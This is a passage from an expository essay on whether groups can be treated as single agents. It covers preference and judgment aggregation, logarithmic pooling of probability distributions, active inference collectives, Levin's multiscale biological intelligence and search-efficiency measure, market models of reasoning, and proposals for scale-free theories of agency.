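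If the principals want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs, the robot needs no such device. It is an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior is a weighted average of theirs, and it shifts weight to whoever predicted better by applying Bayes' rule. AIXI reweights its hypotheses in the same way. When Harsanyi's condition holds and the principals share their beliefs, the weights never change.

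The bet looks less attractive to an outsider, because Alice's and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 if they bet and 40 if they split the cake, whatever the true chance of a red cake. If the colours are equally likely, each has an expected utility of 15 from betting and 20 from sharing. As with the duel, both principals welcome the policy only because at least one of them is wrong.

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because learning that Bob is 90% sure of green might make Alice less sure of red. They also note that the principals must stay willing to uphold the agreement after it has settled their bets, when the loser has a good reason to leave.

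### Voting on connected questions

Even a group whose members all want the same thing may fail to act as one agent if its judgments contradict one another. Suppose a chess club's three committee members vote on whether membership will fall (p), whether the club must raise its fees if membership falls (if p then q), and whether it must raise its fees (q):

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
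| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group voting by majority can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each member is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions.

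In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They should do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each premise, but every employee rejects one, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

The problem can also build up over months. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit which answers are consistent.

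List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem in general. No procedure meets all these conditions:

- It works for every combination of members' judgments, provided that each member answers every question, is consistent and accepts whatever follows from their answers.
- The group's own judgments meet the same standards.
- All members count equally.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

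We can prove this for three members using only the committee's votes. Under the last two conditions, only the number of yes votes can matter. One yes vote and two yes votes must lead to opposite answers, since otherwise the group would accept both a statement and its negation, or neither. If two votes are enough to accept a statement and one is not, we get the same contradiction as under majority voting. If one vote is enough and two are not, the group accepts q and rejects "if p then q", which is also a contradiction because logicians count "if p then q" as true whenever q is true.

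*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority voting produces consistent group judgments if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose own judgments are consistent. The committee's members can't be lined up this way.

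A more dependable solution is to stop voting on every proposition separately. The committee could vote only on the premises and accept what follows from them, so it would raise the fees. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that groups can be rational agents in this way. The group's judgment on a proposition still depends entirely on its members' judgments, but it can depend on their judgments about other propositions too. Knowing every member's view on the fees would therefore not be enough to predict the committee's decision.

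This makes the group consistent but less responsive to its members. The committee raises the fees although two of its three members oppose the increase, and the employees give up a pay rise that all of them want to keep. Deciding this way also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. If member 2 votes no on p, the committee no longer has the premises it needs to raise the fees.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions don't naturally describe how real groups reach judgments. Members usually talk before they vote and may change their minds or redefine the question. This weakens the claim that such groups are common, though a group that does vote on connected questions still faces the dilemma.

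A group also needs more than consistent judgments to be an agent. Pettit (2023) starts from "purposive flexibility", the ability to pursue a purpose in changing circumstances, and adds that members must go along with the group, and that the group must have an authorised voice and be able to commit itself. Legg and Hutter's measure requires none of this. A committee that contradicts itself still has a policy and a score, although the score may be low if the committee keeps undermining its own plans.

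### Pooling probability distributions

While Harsanyi and his successors ask what a group should want, given its members, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when the members gain by merging into one agent. Borrowing from active inference, they describe an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it tends to bring about. Member i's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so members place more value on outcomes to which they give more probability. They choose the logarithm because developers train neural networks to give real data a high log-probability.

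They combine the members by logarithmic pooling, which is the weighted geometric mean that Dietrich uses for beliefs:

$$P(o)=\frac1Z\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the pool is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, so the pool is also another form of Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The alternative is linear pooling, the ordinary weighted average. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with two equally weighted distributions, (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). Their logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97), while their linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75). In a logarithmic pool, a member who gives an outcome almost no probability nearly vetoes it.

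A member gains from merging if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Suppose Lena and Raj both like the park best but disagree about the museum and the cinema:

| | Park | Museum | Cinema | Expected utility for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena alone | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Raj alone | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |
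| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

In the first two rows, the expected utility is only that of the member named. The logarithmic pool is better for both members. Each member makes the other's second choice much less likely, and most of that probability goes to the park. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can gain in this way if there are at least three outcomes and no member has all the weight.

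With only two outcomes, they prove that two members with different beliefs can't both gain. The pool's probability for either outcome always lies between the members' probabilities, and there is no third outcome whose probability could fall to make both members' favourites more likely. If one member gives the park 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79, so the second gains and the first loses. If they give it 0.9 and 0.2, the pool gives it 0.6, and both lose because each one's favourite becomes less likely.

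Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues compare it to choosing a dictator at random, which resembles Alexander and colleagues' choice of a leader by lot. The averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the members' distributions are on average, and each member also dislikes the outcomes that only the others favour. The weighted average of the members' gains therefore can't be positive, so if one member gains, another must lose.

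Even with logarithmic pooling, some sets of members are incompatible, and at least one member loses no matter how they are weighted. A member that gains may itself be a pool of smaller members, one of which can lose. So a department might benefit from joining a company while one of its teams does not.

The gains also depend on the theory's odd baseline, in which Lena chooses at random from her own distribution when she is alone. If she always went to the park instead, her expected utility would be about −0.105, which is better than she could get from any pool.

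Lee and colleagues also show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions. Being able to split an agent into subagents mathematically is therefore not evidence that it contains them, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the components correspond to identifiable parts of a real network.

### Which groups have a single goal

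Whether a single-agent theory can cover a group depends on what its members disagree about:

| Members' goals | Members' beliefs | How a single-agent theory can cover the group |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Directly |
| Same | Different | As an agent whose prior is a weighted average of the members' priors |
| Different | Same | As an agent with a weighted sum of their utilities, once someone has chosen the weights |
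| Different | Different | Only by sometimes overruling unanimous members, making one member a dictator, or letting the weights shift |

Many groups in formal work belong in the first two rows because their designers made them that way. Bernstein and colleagues gave all their agents the same reward, and Wolpert and colleagues designed private rewards so that each agent would serve the group's goal. Families, parties and international bodies usually belong in the last row.

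An examiner who doesn't want to choose weights or impose a reward can report each member's expected reward separately. One joint policy is then better than another if it is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. This leaves many policies unranked, including the one that earned Lena 0.9 and Raj 0.2 and the one that earned them 0.5 each. A single group score would rank these two, but the ranking would depend on how much Lena counts compared with Raj.

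## Theories meant to hold at every scale

We had to assume that Lena and Raj each have a goal before we could ask whether they share one. But Lena is a collection of cells, and she can want to finish a report and also want to go to bed. Some researchers therefore start from the idea that every individual is already a collective. If they are right, a correct theory of one person would also cover cells and companies without being extended.

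Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, call intelligence a "social fractal", meaning that it has a similar social structure at every scale. Their main example is the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. One area of the cortex specialises in reading, although people invented writing too recently for such an area to have evolved. They conclude that all areas of the cortex share one general way of learning, and they compare each area to a person who has become an expert. They believe that each area is itself a community of neurons that learn to model their neighbours.

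This is a suggestive picture, but it comes without a formula. Active inference is an attempt to supply the mathematics.

### Acting to avoid surprise

An agent in active inference has a model of how its situation produces its observations, and its beliefs about its situation are probabilities. Its preferences are also probabilities, so an agent that wants to be warm also, in some sense, expects to be warm. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. For example, an observation with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits.

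The agent tries to keep its expected surprise low. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its preferences. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or turn it on.

Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard, because the agent would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. It therefore minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. The main ingredient is a measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

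$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose a robot gives the kitchen a preference of 0.9 and the hall 0.1, but believes with a probability of 0.8 that it is in the hall. The distance between its beliefs and its preferences is about 1.97 bits. Changing rooms would swap the two probabilities and reduce the distance to about 0.06 bits, so the robot moves without needing a separate reward.

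The theory also defines the boundary between an agent and its environment statistically, as a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of the states through which the outside affects the inside and those through which the inside affects the outside. One can draw such a boundary around a cell or a person, and in principle around a company. Supporters of the theory therefore hope that a group of active inference agents can itself be an active inference agent.

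### Two agents on a ring

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, used a simulation to try to connect individual and collective behaviour. Researchers had built collective behaviour into earlier simulations, for example by giving each agent an inborn tendency to specialise. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted it to arise from the agents' abilities.

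Two agents occupy a ring of 60 cells. Each has a private target and a target shared with its partner, and it likes both equally. At each step, an agent can move one cell in either direction or stay put. Neither agent knows its own position, but each has a chemical sensor that responds more often in one region of the ring, and each can see exactly how far away its partner is and how the partner last moved. The sensor's maximum probability of responding is 0.99 for the strong agent and 0.05 for the weak one.

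Kaufmann and colleagues then switched two abilities on and off. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, lets the weak agent use its partner as a landmark. The weak agent knows its partner's targets, so if the partner stays put, it is probably at one of them, and the weak agent can work out its own position from the distance between them. Goal alignment makes both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times from random starting positions.

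| Abilities | Weak agent's search | Targets pursued | Group's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Shared and private about equally | Poor |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | Shared and private about equally | No clear improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Mostly shared | Clearly better |
| Both | Clearly improved | Shared | Best |

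In a typical run with both abilities, the strong agent worked out where it was after 25 to 50 steps and soon settled at the target. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's behaviour.

The individual results show how an agent with poor senses can benefit from a better-informed partner. Kaufmann and colleagues add that more theory of mind isn't always better, since an agent that relies too much on its partner may follow it when it is confident but wrong.

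The group results are harder to interpret. To score the group, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair, each in its own world. They compared the distribution of all these agents' positions, relative to the shared target in their world, with a bell curve centred on that target. The distance between the two distributions is the group's free energy, and a lower value is better. Most members of this group never meet, and the group has no senses or actions of its own.

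The researchers also chose what the group "expects", and that choice largely determines the result. Suppose every agent ends up exactly at a target, and the unaligned agents choose the shared target half the time. If the researchers had made the group expect half its members at the shared target and a quarter at each private one, the unaligned agents would match that expectation and the aligned agents would be 1 bit away. This would reverse the ranking without any change in the agents' behavior.

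Kaufmann and colleagues say that the group's performance emerges without outside incentives, but they turned on goal alignment themselves and concede that this step may seem artificial. They also call the models exploratory. The simulation shows that free energy can describe both levels, but it does not yet show that a group of such agents forms a goal of its own.

### Collectives of cells

In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, the biologist Michael Levin describes single bodies as "multiscale collective intelligences", in which each layer, from molecular networks upwards, has goals and some skill at reaching them.

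In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) give the account in more detail, adopting William James's idea of intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by varying means. Animals do this when they walk around an obstacle. Cells and tissues do it in spaces that are harder to see, such as the space of possible gene activity patterns or body shapes. A larger system steers its parts by changing the options open to them, so the parts can serve a goal they know nothing about. A system's "cognitive light cone" is Levin's term for the scale of the goals it can reliably reach.

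The most striking evidence comes from planarian flatworms. A middle piece cut from one normally grows back into a worm with one head. Before the cut, researchers can alter the pattern of electrical voltages in the worm's tissue with drugs that let charged particles through cell membranes. The altered worm still looks normal and has one head, but when they cut it, the middle piece grows two heads, and so do pieces from later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore affects which shape the cells will build after an injury.

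In another experiment, which Scientific American describes, Levin trained flatworms to cross a rough surface for food and then cut off their heads. Two weeks later, worms regrown from the tails of trained animals learned to approach the food faster than worms regrown from untrained ones, so some trace of the training had survived the loss of the brain.

### Measuring the efficiency of a search

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number for comparing such different systems. They first describe the task as a problem space, a concept that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in 1972 for human and computer problem solving. Their version includes the states a system can be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system looks. Each move uses resources such as time or energy.

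The search efficiency K compares the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves with the system's own average cost:

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

If a blind search takes 1,000,000 steps and the system takes 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and K is 3. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means the system is ten times as efficient.

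Their first example is an amoeba crawling towards food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that it would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach the food by moving randomly and about 100 seconds by following a chemical trail, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks would halve the estimate for random movement and lower K by 0.3, so the result is fairly stable.

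Their second example is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride, which destroys its head within three days. By day 37, the worm has typically grown a new head that tolerates the barium, and the levels of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts, the working copies of its genes, have changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm needed the right combination of ten of these transcripts, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm takes 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

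They call this a conservative estimate, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption about ten transcripts:

| Transcripts that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

The baseline also assumes that nine correct changes are no better than none. If each correct change instead helped a little, and all the cells kept any change that helped, they could test every transcript in a single round, and ten rounds would take 12.5 days. The real worm takes three times as long, so its K would be about −0.5. Keeping what works is arguably already a simple form of intelligence, but it is a much smaller achievement than beating chance by a factor of 10²¹.

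### Who chooses the problem

The choice of problem space can matter as much as the baseline. On a straight track of 1,000 steps with a wall at the start, a random walker needs 1,000,000 steps on average to reach the far end. Someone who walks straight there needs 1,000 and has a K of 3. If the track slopes down, a ball rolling along it has the same K.

We could object that a ball can't roll uphill. If we count uphill moves as physically impossible, the blind search can't make them either. The search then goes straight to the end, as the ball does, so the ball's K is 0. Whether the ball is as intelligent as the walker therefore depends on whether we treat the slope as part of the task or as part of how the ball solves it. The same question arises for the amoeba's chemical machinery.

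K also grows with the size of the task, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that it is automatically adjusted for difficulty. On a track of 10,000 steps, the ball and the walker both have a K of 4, though neither has become better at finding its way. The K values for the stages of a task add up only if the ratios for the stages multiply. Someone who walks two tracks of 1,000 steps in a row takes 2,000 steps instead of 2,000,000, so K stays at 3.

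Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its baseline. In their example of a small circuit of neurons, a random search could run through connection strengths, firing rates or exact sequences of electrical pulses, and the value of K would be very different for each. They see an advantage in the formula because researchers must state these choices openly to use it.

That is an advantage, and the choices matter less when two systems face the same problem. If one system takes 1,000 steps and another takes 2,000, their K values differ by 0.3 whatever the baseline. But in that case we could compare the steps directly. The baseline is needed mainly to compare systems on different problems, such as amoebas with flatworms, and there the choice of baseline can determine the result.

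Comparing groups with individuals raises the problem of resources again. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the blind search all 100,000 of the worm's stem cells. If the baseline were a single blind cell, K would rise from 21 to 26, and the extra five points would reflect only the number of stem cells in the worm.

### Markets that reason as one agent

Markets are a more exact way to build an individual out of a collective. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Eric Baum described a program whose parts buy and sell the right to act. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells control to the next bidder. Parts that run out of money disappear, and new ones enter as variations on successful ones.

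Suppose a task has two steps and pays 10 at the end. Several parts can do the second step, and competition pushes their bids for control up to 9. A part that can do the first step can then sell control for 9, so it makes a profit if it paid 8 for control. If a part makes a mess of the task, the others bid little to take over, and it loses money. The reward thus reaches the part that did the first step, even though the task paid nothing for that step. This is another way to divide credit between workers and experts, and it doesn't require calculating what would have happened without each member.

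Baum tested the program on puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. When he rewarded it for partial progress and gave it a few simple features of the puzzles, it learned to solve puzzles of any size.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used a market to describe how one reasoner should form beliefs about mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. The reasoner sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

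For example, suppose that no fast program can predict certain distant digits of π. If the reasoner kept giving a probability of 0.3 to each of these digits being a 7, a trader could make money by repeatedly selling shares that pay out if the digit is a 7, because only about a tenth of them would pay. To prevent this, the reasoner's probability has to approach 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists and that its probabilities eventually converge and become consistent with one another, but their algorithm is far too slow to use.

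Even an ordinary Bayesian agent can be described as a market, with changes in its beliefs as the results of bets. Suppose Lena and Raj have £50 each and bet all of it on the weather, dividing it between rain and dry weather according to their own probabilities. Lena puts £45 on rain and Raj puts £5. If it rains, they split the whole £100 in proportion to those bets, so Lena gets £90 and Raj £10. Critch and Russell's shared robot gives them weights in the same proportion after one rainy day.

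These markets still don't give us one theory for all levels, because a market is a different kind of thing from its traders. A trader has a budget and tries to make money, while Garrabrant's reasoner has beliefs but no goals. Baum's program has a goal only because someone pays it for solving puzzles.

### Agents made of agents

*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) asks for a theory without this gap. Jan Kulveit leads a research group that studies systems of people and AI. He notes that many agents consist of other agents, such as companies made up of departments, and argues that nobody has a good mathematical theory of them. He sets three requirements:

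- The whole and its parts must be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- The theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts.
- Its objects must represent beliefs, goals and intentions.

Kulveit also wants each level to have beliefs and goals about the others, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He hopes eventually to express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. His precedent is game theory, which formalized ideas about conflict previously found only in places like military manuals and books on board games.

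Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Cartesian frames describe actions better than beliefs or goals. Kulveit likes active inference because it expresses almost everything as beliefs. Lee and colleagues pool probability distributions, which meets the first requirement because the result is also a distribution, but pooling leaves out most of what happens when members negotiate.

Richard Ngo makes a similar appeal in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025). He compares active inference with expected utility theory. Utility theory can describe agents that bargain or compete, but it takes their goals as given. Active inference treats goals and beliefs as the same kind of thing, but has no good account of how an agent's goals might bargain with each other. Ngo wants to combine the two in a theory of agents as coalitions of cooperating subagents.

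A scale-free theory applies the same rules at every layer. As one commenter on Kulveit's post points out, a theory with three layers that do three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. A theory can be scale-free without giving the top layer most of the power. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which is a weak agent made of much stronger ones.

Both proposals are still research programmes, and few people work on them. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists Ngo and Kulveit under a broader area that has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

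### What a theory of everything can tell apart

These theories may apply to too many systems. If an observer can choose the goal after seeing what a system does, every system succeeds. For example, we can describe a stone as an agent that prefers to stay where it is, and it will satisfy this preference almost perfectly. Hochberg even counts crystals as a minimal case of intelligence.

The observer's choice of description can have practical consequences. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a company run entirely by AI agents, which different observers could describe as a market, a system that predicts its surroundings or a utility maximiser. The company might be aligned with what people want under one description and misaligned under another.

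Critics have also objected to using psychological words for cells. Fred Adams, who opposed the extended mind, argues that real thought requires representations that can be false, and that people who say cells learn or decide are using those words too loosely. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that the flatworm's voltage pattern represents how many heads it should grow after an injury, which can differ from how many it has. The pattern does more than record the present, but Adams could say that it only causes the new heads and doesn't represent them. Other critics found that some well-known experiments on learning in single cells were hard to repeat.

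Levin's main reply is to treat a claim that a system has a goal as a claim about which tools work on it, and to judge the claim by whether it leads to new predictions and control. Kulveit uses a similar test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a collective is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict what it does. By this standard, a company usually qualifies, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't.

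We can make the test more precise by counting bits. Suppose an ant colony makes 1,000 choices between left and right, and listing them takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "go towards the nearest food" takes 60 bits to state and is right 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 286 more, so the goal saves about 650 bits. A goal invented afterwards to fit every choice would have to contain the whole list, so it would save nothing. The test therefore rules out most arbitrary goals, but the ball still passes it, because its behaviour also follows from a very short rule.

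A small ridge across the track would distinguish the walker from the ball, because the walker would climb over it and the ball would stop behind it. James's definition requires this flexibility, but K measures it only if the task includes such obstacles. The flatworm passes a similar test when it grows a working head in a chemical that destroys its old one. To test a group, a researcher could state its collective goal in advance, block its usual route to that goal and see whether it finds another.

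Other measures are meant to distinguish real collectives from collections of individuals. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) subtracts the information that the members process separately from the information that the whole system processes. Suppose two members each hold a random bit. At the next step, the first member's bit becomes the exclusive-or of the two, and the second member draws a new random bit. Neither member's old bit carries any information about that member's next bit, but together the old bits determine the first member's next bit, so the difference is 1 bit. If both members instead hold copies of the same random bit and never change it, the difference is −1 bit. The measure therefore distinguishes these pairs, but it doesn't depend on whether the exclusive-or is useful to them.

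A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a test for whether a group has an intention of its own. A choice shows intent if some beliefs and goals would make it better than every alternative. Suppose Lena and Raj can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each person's choice could be intentional, because each might believe that the other can predict and beat anything except a coin toss. But the pair can't have an intention in tossing both coins, because the expected utility is the average of the pair's utilities for the four possible results. That average can't be higher than the best of the four, which the pair could have chosen directly. If both show heads, the pair can have an intention, since it might value that result most.
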